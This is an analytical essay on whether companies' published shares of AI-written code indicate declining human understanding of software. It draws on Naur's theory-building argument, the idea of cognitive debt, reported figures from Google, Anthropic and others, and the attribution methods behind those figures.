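# The share of code written by AI as a sign of declining human understanding

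## Why would the share of code written by AI say anything about human understanding?

Since 2024, large technology companies have published figures for their AI-authored share, meaning the fraction of new code, counted in some unit and over some part of the company's work, that the company attributes to AI. On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

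People read the share of code written by AI in two ways. Pichai presents it as a productivity figure. He lists it among the ways Google uses its own products before its customers do, alongside a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished together six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor calls this kind of claim "pretty impossible to fact-check". Google's newer figures are also about productivity. Teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search used a recent Google model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

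Other readers take the same rise as a warning that people know their software less well. Bailey (2026), in *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, writes that AI speeds up output but wears away developers' understanding. The two readings could both be true, since a team can ship faster and know less. The phrase "approved by engineers" doesn't show how well the engineers understand the code, because an engineer can approve a change after studying it for an hour or after glancing at the test results.

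### How code reaches a product

Software starts as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read and a computer can run after translating it. To fix a fault or add a feature, a programmer edits a private copy of this text and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. The programmer then submits the edit as a proposed change. In code review, a colleague or sometimes an automated reviewer reads the change and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, the programmer merges the change, which means adding it to the team's shared codebase, from which the company builds its product. Programmers also write many drafts, one-off scripts and experiments that they throw away, so merged code is only part of what they write.

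For most of the history of programming, the person who submitted a change had typed it. Code completion tools can write part of the change by proposing the next characters or lines while the programmer types. The programmer accepts, edits or ignores each proposal, still working through the code line by line. Coding agents change the job much more. The programmer describes what the change should achieve, and the agent writes, runs and edits code over many steps until there is something to submit. Pichai describes Google's engineers as "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces".

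A half-line that a programmer accepted while typing and a thousand-line change from an agent can both count as AI-generated, even though the programmer has very different amounts of contact with the code in the two cases.

### From authorship to understanding

It takes four claims to get from the share to a loss of understanding, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Writing code builds a mental model: a picture, in the writer's head, of what the code does, why it does it that way and what would happen if someone changed it. Experiments can test this by giving people tasks on code they wrote and on code an AI wrote for them. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran one with 35 participants, who on average finished a search for planted errors 20% faster in their own code.
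2. AI now does the writing. The evidence here is the companies' own figures, which are only as good as their attribution, the procedure that decides whether a given piece of code counts as AI's or a person's.
3. The person therefore does not build the model. This follows only if nothing besides writing builds one, so studies of code review bear on it, as do observations of how closely people steer and question the tool while it works.
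4. A rising share therefore means falling understanding. The claim has now passed from one person and one change to a whole company over several years. Direct support would have to come from measurements of understanding over the same period. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, offer a partial comparison, because they took over a kind of writing that people once did by hand.

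Most of this argument appears in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), by Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria. Storey argues that the effort of writing code, even messy code, leaves a developer with at least a partial mental model of it. A developer who gets the same code from an AI may accept it without building as full a model, and across a team these gaps add up over time. Her argument depends on whether developers study the code they accept, but the AI-authored share counts a line the same way whether the developer accepted it unread or studied it first.

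Oertel and colleagues give a reason why writing code should matter for understanding it. Someone hunting for an error in their own code can compare the code with what they remember writing, and why. With unfamiliar code, they can only trace what it does and check that against the description of the task. A person who prompted an AI is probably somewhere in between, because they wrote the prompts, judged the output and fitted it in. If so, authorship is a matter of degree, but the share is calculated by classing each piece of code as written by either a human or an AI.

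Some engineers think the inference goes wrong in its third claim. Storey (2026), replying on her blog to readers' comments, reports the objection of Michael Würsch and others that lost understanding is a failure of engineering discipline. They argue that clear specifications, rigorous review, extensive tests and explicit documentation of the architecture should prevent it, whoever or whatever writes the code. Storey agrees in principle, but answers that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to hold back deliberately for its understanding to keep pace. Her answer seems reasonable, but it weakens the inference into a claim about averages. Some teams will keep up and others won't, and nobody can tell which from the share alone.

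### Naur's argument about where a program's knowledge lives

The idea that people come to know a program by making it is much older than AI coding. Storey traces it to *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

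Naur thought that understanding a program comes down to three abilities. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world it deals with, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond well to a demand for change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that no document could contain all of this, because seeing such a resemblance, like recognising a face, can't be reduced to rules.

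In one of his two cases, group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Several of its major proposals still made no use of facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. The members of group A saw the problem instantly and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

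In Naur's terms, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

Naur's group B could ask group A about the design. If an agent worked out the design and no person followed it, nobody can answer such questions, and by Naur's definition the program is dead on the day it ships, even if it runs well. A practitioner in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review by Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), compares the agent to a senior engineer who leaves the company. The engineer's understanding survives in memory, notes and chat history, while the knowledge in an AI session's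 context disappears when the session ends.

Still, Naur's argument supports the inference less than people who cite him might suppose. By programming he meant the whole activity of design and implementation, in which people match some part of the world to what a computer can do. He thought a programmer's theory of a program comes from this activity rather than from typing, and a person who settles the design and leaves the code to an agent may still be doing much of that activity. He also believed that newcomers could acquire the theory of a program they had not written by working closely with people who already had it. His evidence is two cases, drawn from his own experience or from people he had spoken to, and neither includes any measurement.

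Naur and Storey disagree about where a system's theory exists, which affects how permanent any loss of understanding would be. Storey holds that the theory is spread over people, documentation, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. If so, a team that no longer understands a system could recover some of the theory from records, which Naur denied. Barn and Clark, in a later reappraisal of Naur's paper, complained that software engineering still concentrated on methods, notations and descriptions of artifacts. A count of code by author is one such description, so it doesn't measure what people can do with the code, which was the subject of Naur's claim.

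### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and more expensive. "Cognitive debt" applies the metaphor to people's knowledge of the code. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources on the subject, most of them articles by practitioners, and adopted a working definition of cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well their current or future work requires them to understand it.

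Cognitive debt depends on how much understanding the code requires, as well as how much the team has. A prototype that a team will throw away next week requires very little, so the team can know almost nothing about it and have no debt. If agents add code faster than people can learn it, the debt grows even though nobody has forgotten anything. People who read the AI-written share as a warning sign often don't distinguish a rise in cognitive debt from a decline in understanding.

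Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion, over time, of a team's shared understanding of a system. Her standard example, which she first told in a blog post (Storey (2026)), is a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight they could not make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when she talked it through with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together. She doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, so the story illustrates the condition better than the cause. Her latest definition, from Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, adds the testable criterion that no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict the impact of a change. She says "no one" deliberately, because no single developer ever understood the whole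 of a large system, and one person's gap does little harm while a colleague can fill it.

Some writers use "comprehension debt" only for the gap between the existing code and what one developer understands of it, while others use it interchangeably with "cognitive debt". *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the lack of understanding that arises when generative AI takes over a large amount of the thinking. Using that definition means assuming much of what a rising share of AI-written code is supposed to show. Tavantzis and colleagues don't specify a cause in their definition, so the link to AI needs evidence.

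Writers who use these terms mix up three things that can decline separately. The first is a person's understanding of a particular piece of code. Oertel and colleagues call this comprehension, defined as how well someone can infer what the code means, judged by a task such as finding errors in it. The second is a team's understanding of its system, which is Storey's subject. Its loss shows when people hesitate to make changes, or when everyone depends on the one or two colleagues who still know how the system works. The third is a person's general skill at programming or thinking through problems. Some early uses of "cognitive debt" were about this skill, including in a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

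A person's programming skill, their understanding of particular code, and their team's understanding of its system can easily differ. An excellent programmer can fail to understand a file that an agent wrote that morning without having lost any skill. A team can understand its system well although its newest member doesn't, and it can go on understanding a system it built years ago while its junior members forget how to program without help. An experiment on short pieces of code therefore doesn't measure a team's understanding of its system, and a survey about fading skills is not evidence about any particular codebase.

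### What a good proxy must do

Inspecting a codebase doesn't show how well people understand it. The practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describe a debt in understanding that builds up unnoticed while "the code works, the tests pass, the features ship", and that becomes apparent when someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. One of them concedes that none of the metrics proposed for this debt measures human understanding directly. A proxy that is easier to measure is therefore attractive, and the share of code written by AI is convenient because companies already publish it.

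A good proxy changes when, and only when, the thing it stands for changes. Suppose the only two engineers who understand a company's payment system resign in the same month. The company's understanding of that system collapses, but the share of its code written by AI does not change. Or suppose a team that has always worked out its designs in detail on a whiteboard starts having an agent type the code, and then checks every line. The AI-written share could rise from zero to nearly 100% within weeks, with little change in what the team knows.

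Every proxy fails sometimes, so invented cases like these don't rule out using the share of code written by AI as a proxy for human understanding. Its usefulness depends on how often it fails in practice, and on whether it also tracks understanding within individual teams, where people understand particular systems. Pichai's 75% covers all of Google. AI could be writing three quarters of the code in every team, or almost all of it in some teams and very little in others.

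## What have companies reported since 2024?

The 75% that Pichai announced in April 2026 was at least the sixth figure Google had given for its own code in eighteen months. The first came on 29 October 2024, when Pichai (2024) told investors on the earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. McKenna (2024), covering the call for Fortune, contrasted the figure with complaints that technology companies were spending huge sums on AI without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings.

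Most of Google's next figures came in answers to questions about staff and costs. In Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked where Google was using generative AI internally and whether it could supplement the workforce, and Pichai answered that the figure was now "well over 30%". Fitzpatrick (2025), a senior vice president, put it at 30% that August in *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), another analyst asked the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, where she could find savings to absorb the rising cost of data centres. She mentioned slower hiring, better use of office space and AI's share of the code, which was nearly half. She returned to the subject in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) on 4 February 2026, saying that AI tools helped engineers do more "with the current footprint". Computer Weekly took this as a sign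 that Alphabet had no need to hire more developers.

Other companies were publishing figures by then, including Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave one in April 2025. Around the same time, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, gives the most detailed account in *When AI builds itself*, an article about AI speeding up its own development. It reports that AI's share of the company's code rose from low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has claimed more than 90%, according to Thubron in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, but estimates that high from Anthropic's leaders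 also count scripts and experiments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a share similar to Anthropic's 80%, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Date | Company and speaker | Share | Wording | Code covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2024 | Google, Sundar Pichai | More than 25% | "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" | All new code | Pichai |
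| 24 Apr 2025 | Google, Sundar Pichai | Well over 30% | "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" | Code checked in | Alphabet |
| Apr 2025 | Microsoft, Satya Nadella | 20–30% | "written by software" | Code in its repositories and some projects | Thubron |
| 18 Aug 2025 | Google, Jen Fitzpatrick | 30% | "AI helps generate"; "reviewed and approved by our engineers" | New code | Fitzpatrick |
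| 29 Oct 2025 | Google, Anat Ashkenazi | Nearly half | "generated by AI" | "All code" | Alphabet |
| 4 Feb 2026 | Google, Anat Ashkenazi | About 50% | "written by coding agents" | "Our code" | Computer Weekly |
| 22 Apr 2026 | Google, Sundar Pichai | 75% | "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | All new code | Pichai |
| Apr 2026 | Snap | At least 65% | Generated by AI (reporter's words) | New code | Jacobs |
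| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, Greg Brockman | About 80% | Authoring or co-authoring (reporter's words) | The company's code | *RSI Is the New AGI* |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | "authored by Claude" | Merged code | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Krishna Rao | "90%-plus" | Written by Claude (reporter's words) | The company's code | Thubron |

Thubron also collects figures from companies that use AI coding tools but aren't known for selling them. Airbnb's chief executive gave 60%, Shopify's president well over half, DoorDash's chief executive close to two-thirds and Robinhood's about 50%. Fubo, a streaming service, reported about 35%, and Compass, an estate agency, 30% to 40%. Chime, a payments company, claimed that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. Thubron warns that the figures are not always comparable, because some cover new code and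 others cover shipped code or any work that AI assisted.

The newest figure comes from GitHub, the platform on which much of the world's software is written. It uses a different unit, the pull request, which is a proposed change to the software. Coding agents opened more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). This covers the platform's users rather than one company's engineers, so it is a useful check on the direction of the trend. But a one-line fix and a thousand-line feature each count as one pull request, and a proposed change may never become part of the software.

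Nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. The nearest substitute it cites is a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. That is well below the figures from the big AI companies, even though it includes code that AI only assisted with.

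### What the words cover

Pichai presented the 25% he reported in October 2024 and the "well over 30%" he reported in April 2025 as the same measure. In October, however, he had described new code that AI generated. In April he recalled the 25% as the share of "code that's checked in" (submitted to the shared codebase) that involved people accepting AI's suggestions. On that wording, a whole change might count if it included a single accepted suggestion. If an engineer submits ten changes of 100 lines each and accepts a ten-line suggestion in three of them, 30% of the changes involve AI, but AI wrote 3% of the lines.

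He was answering a question from memory and may have meant nothing different, but reports on the same call gave different quantities. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) puts the share of employees accepting AI-suggested code above 30 percent. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) describes the 30% as a share of all code and, a sentence later, as nearly one in three code changes. The April 2026 statement is much clearer, but ETV Bharat's *Sundar Pichai Says 75% Of New Code At Google Is Generated* (2026) still misreported "up from 50%" as a rise of 50 per cent.

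Google's own figures don't form a smooth series either. Fitzpatrick wrote in August 2025 that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code. Ten weeks later Ashkenazi said that AI generated nearly half of all code. Either the share had grown by about two-thirds, or the August number was old, or the two executives were counting different things. In February 2026 Ashkenazi gave almost the same number as in October but credited "coding agents" with it. Yet Pichai wrote in April that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which would be odd if agents had already been producing half the code in February. Ashkenazi probably used "coding agents" to mean any AI tool that writes code. The distinction matters here because programmers have far less contact with an agent's code than with completions they accept while typing.

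Nadella's phrase "written by software" is broader still, because it would also cover the output of the ordinary, non-AI programs that programmers have used for decades to write repetitive code. It is also unclear what his 20% to 30% is a fraction of. Thubron reports that he was describing the code in Microsoft's repositories and some projects, while Jacobs mentions only some projects. Repositories hold old code as well as new, so 20% to 30% of all the code in Microsoft's repositories would be a far larger claim than the same share of what its engineers had written recently.

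Anthropic says Claude authored over 80% of its merged code, while Brockman's claim, as reported, also includes code that OpenAI's models co-authored. A model could be co-author of a change after contributing nearly all of it or hardly any. *RSI Is the New AGI* uses "authorship or co-authorship" for both companies' figures, which makes the two claims look more alike than they are in the companies' own words.

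Google has also changed how it describes the engineers' role. When it first reported a figure, of 25%, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* found the words "reviewed and accepted by engineers" more interesting than the number, because they meant that no AI-generated code reached users without human review, despite Google's automated testing. In April 2026 Pichai wrote only "approved", though Jacobs added "reviewed" when reporting the announcement. One missing word in a product post is weak evidence about how Google's engineers work, and Ashkenazi had said as recently as February that they reviewed what the agents wrote. Still, the change from "accepted" to "approved" would fit a shift from taking suggestions while typing to signing off on finished changes. If that shift happened, engineers now tend to engage with the code later, and the rise from 25% to 75% reflects a change in the kind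 of work as well as in the amount of AI-generated code.

### Pichai calls the number "meaningless"

In October 2026 Pichai dismissed the 75% figure, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, "That number in our world today is like meaningless". He explained that "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

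"Influenced" is a much looser standard than "generated", so the figure doesn't mean that AI now writes all of Google's code. An engineer who asks a chatbot how a function works and then writes every line herself has produced code that AI influenced. By that standard the share is 100%, and it would stay there even if engineers went from consulting the AI now and then to leaving everything to it.

Pichai described what engineers were getting done instead of giving the percentage. According to Mint, he said they were using Argon for complex projects, including some that affect millions of lines of code. He added that in the four weeks since its launch they had submitted more changes and reversed fewer. Mint cautions that these before-and-after figures don't establish how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. The figures also serve as advertising for a model Google had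 just released. Google's share of AI-written code had already reached 75%, which left little room to report further growth.

Pichai's remark is some evidence that the share of code written by AI is a poor proxy for understanding, but weaker evidence than it may seem. He can see how Google's engineers use AI, and he thinks the share no longer reflects how deeply AI is involved in their work. He was talking about AI's role and about productivity, though, and none of the measures he offers in its place tracks what engineers know. The most relevant may be the projects that change millions of lines, because no engineer can read a change of that size in full.

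Anthropic's article quotes an unnamed employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". This single remark can't show how many of the engineers behind the 80% figure have such days.

### Who gains from a high figure

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, so reporting a high share of AI-written code in their own products also promotes those tools. The Pragmatic Engineer noted in 2024 that Google was "invested in making GenAI a success". Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, wrote that Anthropic's article contained some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Jacobs writes that some teams at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models, so Google's 75% may include code written with a rival's tool and partly promote that tool instead.

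Companies like Snap and Airbnb have other reasons to publish the share of their code written by AI. A high share suggests to investors that the company can build more with fewer people. Semafor noted that Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as its share reached 65%. Thubron calls the percentage "the new tech firm flex" and suspects that much of the industry thinks a high number is worth the bad publicity that comes with layoffs.

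No outside body checks companies' figures for the share of code written by AI, and there is no common standard to audit them against. Each company picks its own unit, decides which code to include, and can choose when to announce the result. For revenue, by contrast, accounting standards define what counts and independent auditors examine the books. Pichai told Kantrowitz that such standards and auditors were a natural next step for testing the safety of AI models.

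A company's interest in reporting a high number isn't a reason to think its figure is false. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number, but it used 80% in the body of its article and put its executives' higher estimate in a footnote. Companies that sell different things also report a rise, and so does GitHub in its count of other people's work. The evidence for an increase is therefore fairly strong, but differing definitions alone may explain a gap of ten or twenty percentage points between two companies.

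### When the share becomes a target

Some companies have made AI use a goal for their staff. Jacobs, citing internal documents, reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the fourth quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in some teams to use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code. Meta also ties employees' performance metrics directly to their AI use, according to a Business Insider report cited by ETV Bharat. Jacobs writes that Google has in some cases made the use of AI tools part of performance reviews, and that its push extends beyond engineers. ETV Bharat also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged employees to use AI at every opportunity.

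Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. People then have a reason to change the measure in the easiest way, which may not change the thing it is supposed to measure.

An engineer at Meta who commits 1,000 lines in a month, 600 of them written by AI, has an AI share of 60%, which is below the company's threshold. If she then asks an agent for 700 lines of additional tests, her share rises to 1,300 out of 1,700, or about 76%. She has still written the same 400 lines by hand, and she understands them as well as she did before. Her share would also rise if she worked out a function in full and then let a completion tool fill in the text she was about to type. In both cases, it would be a mistake to read the higher share as a sign of lost understanding.

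A target can also reduce understanding. Suppose the same engineer would normally write the hardest part of a system herself, in order to learn it, but hands it to an agent because her performance review is coming up. Because of the target, the AI-written share of her code rises and her understanding falls. The published percentage would look the same in all these cases, so a company that sets such a target makes its figure harder to interpret.

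There is little direct evidence of how often employees respond to targets in this way. The closest is a 404 Media (2026) report on discontent inside Google, where employees were sharing memes about the failings of the company's AI tools. One unnamed employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", such as the claim that a project would have taken far longer without AI. He said that he could easily have AI generate 100 tasks, but that finishing the job still needed human intervention and took as long as ever. This is one person's account, and it concerns claimed time savings rather than the share of code. A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and refines them in response. Even so, the employee's account fits Goodhart's law, because the countable output rises while the work takes as long as before.

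Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, and that its engineers are producing more code because they use AI to write more of it. If so, they have no reason to pad their line counts, which makes Anthropic's figure somewhat easier to trust than one from a company with a quota. But this assurance doesn't cover the use of Claude, which engineers may feel expected to use because their company makes it.

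## How is the share computed, and how much does the method change it?

A company calculates its AI-authored share by dividing the code it credits to AI by all the code it counts. It has to choose a unit and decide how to treat code that was not newly written by a person or an AI, such as text copied from another file, and lines that an AI wrote and a person then altered. Companies rarely mention any of this in their announcements, but several have documented their methods elsewhere, mostly in research posts and in manuals for the dashboards they offer customers.

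### Characters typed and accepted

Google published a formula in June 2024. Two of its engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the fraction of code that engineers create with the help of code completion as

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

If an engineer types the first 12 characters of a line and accepts a suggestion for the other 28, the share for that line is 70%. Across Google, the share was 50%. Two years earlier, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported 3% of new code, also measured in characters. Most of that came from suggestions that finished a single line, which supplied 21 characters on average.

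These were completions, so an engineer was at the keyboard for each one, and in 2024 Google's engineers accepted only 37% of those that stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second. But Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that the code's author "increasingly becomes a reviewer".

The formula overstates AI's share in some ways and understates it in others. Google leaves pasted text out of the denominator, which raises the share because much of what engineers paste is older code that people wrote. But engineers also paste code from chatbots, and leaving that out lowers the share. The definition doesn't specify how to count accepted characters that the engineer soon deletes. Tabachnyk and Nikolov don't say how they treated pasted text, so the 3% and the 50% may have slightly different denominators, although that could hardly explain a rise of this size.

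The 50% is harder to reconcile with the "more than a quarter" that Pichai gave investors in October 2024, less than five months after the post. AI use at Google almost certainly hadn't halved over the summer. A wider denominator would explain the difference. If engineers accept 100 characters and type 100, the published formula gives 50%. For the accepted characters to be a quarter of all new code, the total must be 400, so another 200 must have come from elsewhere, such as pasted text or the output of conventional programs. That is plausible in a codebase as large as Google's, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

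Google doesn't appear to have published a definition for the 75% that Pichai announced in April 2026, so the size and meaning of the rise are both uncertain. If the 75% uses the same measure as the figure Pichai gave investors in October 2024, the share has tripled since then, but if it uses the measure in the June 2024 post, the share has risen by half.

### When the definition changes and the work doesn't

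Windsurf, a code editor from Cognition, is the clearest example of how the method changes the number. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* gives the formula as 100 × W ÷ (W + D), where W is the number of new bytes of code from Windsurf's AI and D is the number the developer typed. (A byte is about one character in ordinary code.) Windsurf measures the share when the developer commits, meaning saves a set of edits to the project's history. It therefore doesn't count AI code that the developer has already deleted, and it counts any bytes the developer typed over the AI's output as the developer's. It leaves large pastes and moved files out of both counts.

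Until 12 June 2025, Cognition counted completions in W but left the edits made by Windsurf's agent out of the calculation altogether. Most customers saw values between 30% and 50%. Cognition then added the agent's edits to W and now tells customers to expect 85% or more, often 95%.

For a customer whose share went from 40% to 90% when the calculation changed, the old figure had missed most of the AI's work. Out of every 100 bytes in the old calculation, 40 came from completions and 60 from the keyboard. If those 60 typed bytes are only 10% of the new total, the total is 600, so the agent must have been writing 500 bytes that nobody counted. The new calculation did not change how well the developers understood their code. Anyone watching the share for signs of trouble would have seen the increase when the calculation changed, not when the agent started writing the code.

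Google's 2024 formula has the same gap, because it covers only completions. If Google extended its measure to cover agents between the autumn of 2025 and April 2026, as its engineers adopted them, part of the rise from 50% to 75% comes from the change in definition. There is no evidence that Google did this, but nothing it has published rules it out.

Other companies have revised their numbers too. GitHub told customers in *Copilot CLI activity now included in usage metrics totals and feature breakdowns* (2026) that the totals on their reports had "changed meaning" and would go up, because they now included work done from the command line. A customer of Cursor, another AI code editor, complained on the company's forum that his team's AI share for October 2025 was now shown as about 40%, when he remembered seeing 18% at the time. The reply in the thread, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code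 metrics changed*, said that Cursor had refined the calculation to make it more accurate, and that the choice of filters could also affect the result. The 18% is only one person's recollection, but Cursor didn't dispute that the figure for a past month could change.

Cognition recommends using its percentage to follow one organisation over time, and warns that two organisations with the same value may be getting different amounts of benefit. The count includes documentation, and a few people building toy projects can push up the average for a whole company. Cognition also thinks that the AI's part is mostly boilerplate, the routine code that programs need in large quantities, while the few per cent that people write by hand is more likely to be the core logic. There can easily be ten or a hundred times as much boilerplate as core logic. A developer whose code is 95% AI-written may therefore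 have personally written most of the code that is hard to understand, but the percentage could be the same if the AI had written most of it.

### Matching merged lines to the tool's records

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is measured in lines rather than characters, as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. In a footnote, Anthropic gives two reasons why this is probably too low. Its attribution system has gaps and misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote by hand. If 800 of 1,000 merged lines are Claude's and 50 of the others are auto-generated, Claude's share of the code written by Claude or a person is 800 out of 950, or 84%.

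Anthropic hasn't described its internal system in detail, but it has published the rules it uses to produce similar figures for Claude Code customers. Under those rules, the procedure starts when a team merges a pull request.

1. The software extracts the lines that the pull request adds.
2. It finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it.
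3. It reduces both sets of lines to a standard form by trimming spaces, making quotation marks uniform and turning capitals into small letters.
4. It compares the two sets, and credits a line to Claude Code if it finds a match. It doesn't credit code that a developer has rewritten so far that more than 20% of it differs.
5. It adds up the matched lines and the total.

The software skips lines of three characters or fewer and lines that hold only brackets. It also ignores files that people don't normally write, such as build output, recorded test data and lock files, which list the exact versions of outside software that a project uses. Anthropic's internal figure seems to treat such files differently, since auto-generated code is listed in the footnote among the lines that aren't Claude's. Anthropic's 80% may therefore not be comparable with a customer's.

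Anthropic describes these metrics as deliberately conservative, and most of the errors do lower the share. Code from a session a month before the merge doesn't count, nor does code that a developer wrote with a rival's tool. One likely error raises it. If an agent moves a function that a person wrote years ago into a new file, the software would presumably credit the lines to the agent, because they are new to that file and the agent has just produced them.

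The same dashboard also reports the percentage of pull requests "with Claude Code", which counts any pull request containing at least one line written with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measure Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the feature, put the share across the company's teams at 70% to 90% in January 2026. It used the phrase "written with Claude Code assistance", which could describe either measure or something in between.

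Cursor also matches lines, but does so on the developer's own computer. The editor stores a signature for every line that its completions or its agent suggest, and compares these signatures with the lines in the developer's later commits. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, it counts deleted lines as well as added ones. Lines without a match go into a category called "Other", including code from other companies' AI. A match can fail if an automatic formatter changes the spacing or if the developer commits from a different machine.

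In the data it supplies to large customers, Cursor subtracts the lines its own AI produced from the total and labels the rest "non-AI". Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* gives the example of a commit that adds 120 lines, 50 from completions and 40 from the agent. The other 30 are "non-AI", which puts the AI share at 75%. A person may have written and so understood those 30 lines, but they could equally be pasted text, a lock file or the work of a different chatbot.

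Customers have asked Cursor how it classifies a line that an AI wrote and a person then changed. In the forum thread *AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*, a representative answered that the editor also tracks later human edits. The customer then asked whether changing a single character would make the line count as human or give it some intermediate status, and got no answer. The rule for edited lines may be the most important one for judging understanding, because a person who has reworked a line has usually had to think about it.

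JetBrains, which makes widely used programming editors, divides committed AI-generated lines by the sum of committed AI-generated and human-written lines. Its *AI activity and impact* lists the tools covered, which include Anthropic and OpenAI agents run inside a JetBrains editor. Older versions of the editors send no data, so an organisation's figure may rise just because its staff install an update.

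All of these methods count code that has at least been committed. Some dashboards show accepted lines instead, and dividing those by merged lines would give a meaningless share. An engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while producing a 10-line pull request, according to *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from Swarmia, which sells engineering metrics.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 90%

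In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly, a qualification that news reports left out.

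Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the 90% claim was wrong on the most natural reading. Its understanding was that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and "more like 50%" across the company. If the count also included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, the share would probably be closer to 90% than to 50%.

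These figures can all be true only if Anthropic's staff were producing a lot of code that they never merged. Suppose AI wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines and all of the unmerged code. For every 100 merged lines, there would have to be 67 unmerged lines to bring AI's total share to 70%, halfway between the two figures, or 400 to bring it to 90%. Since agents can write a new script for each check, even 400 isn't absurd.

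Redwood's estimate also has weaknesses. It rests on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and Redwood had no access to the company's records. But later evidence fits the estimate fairly well. Redwood expected Amodei's prediction to take 9 to 15 months to come true under a reasonable definition. In May 2026, 14 months after he made it, Anthropic reported more than 80% of merged lines by a method it considers conservative. Amodei seems to have correctly predicted where the share was heading but expected it to get there too soon.

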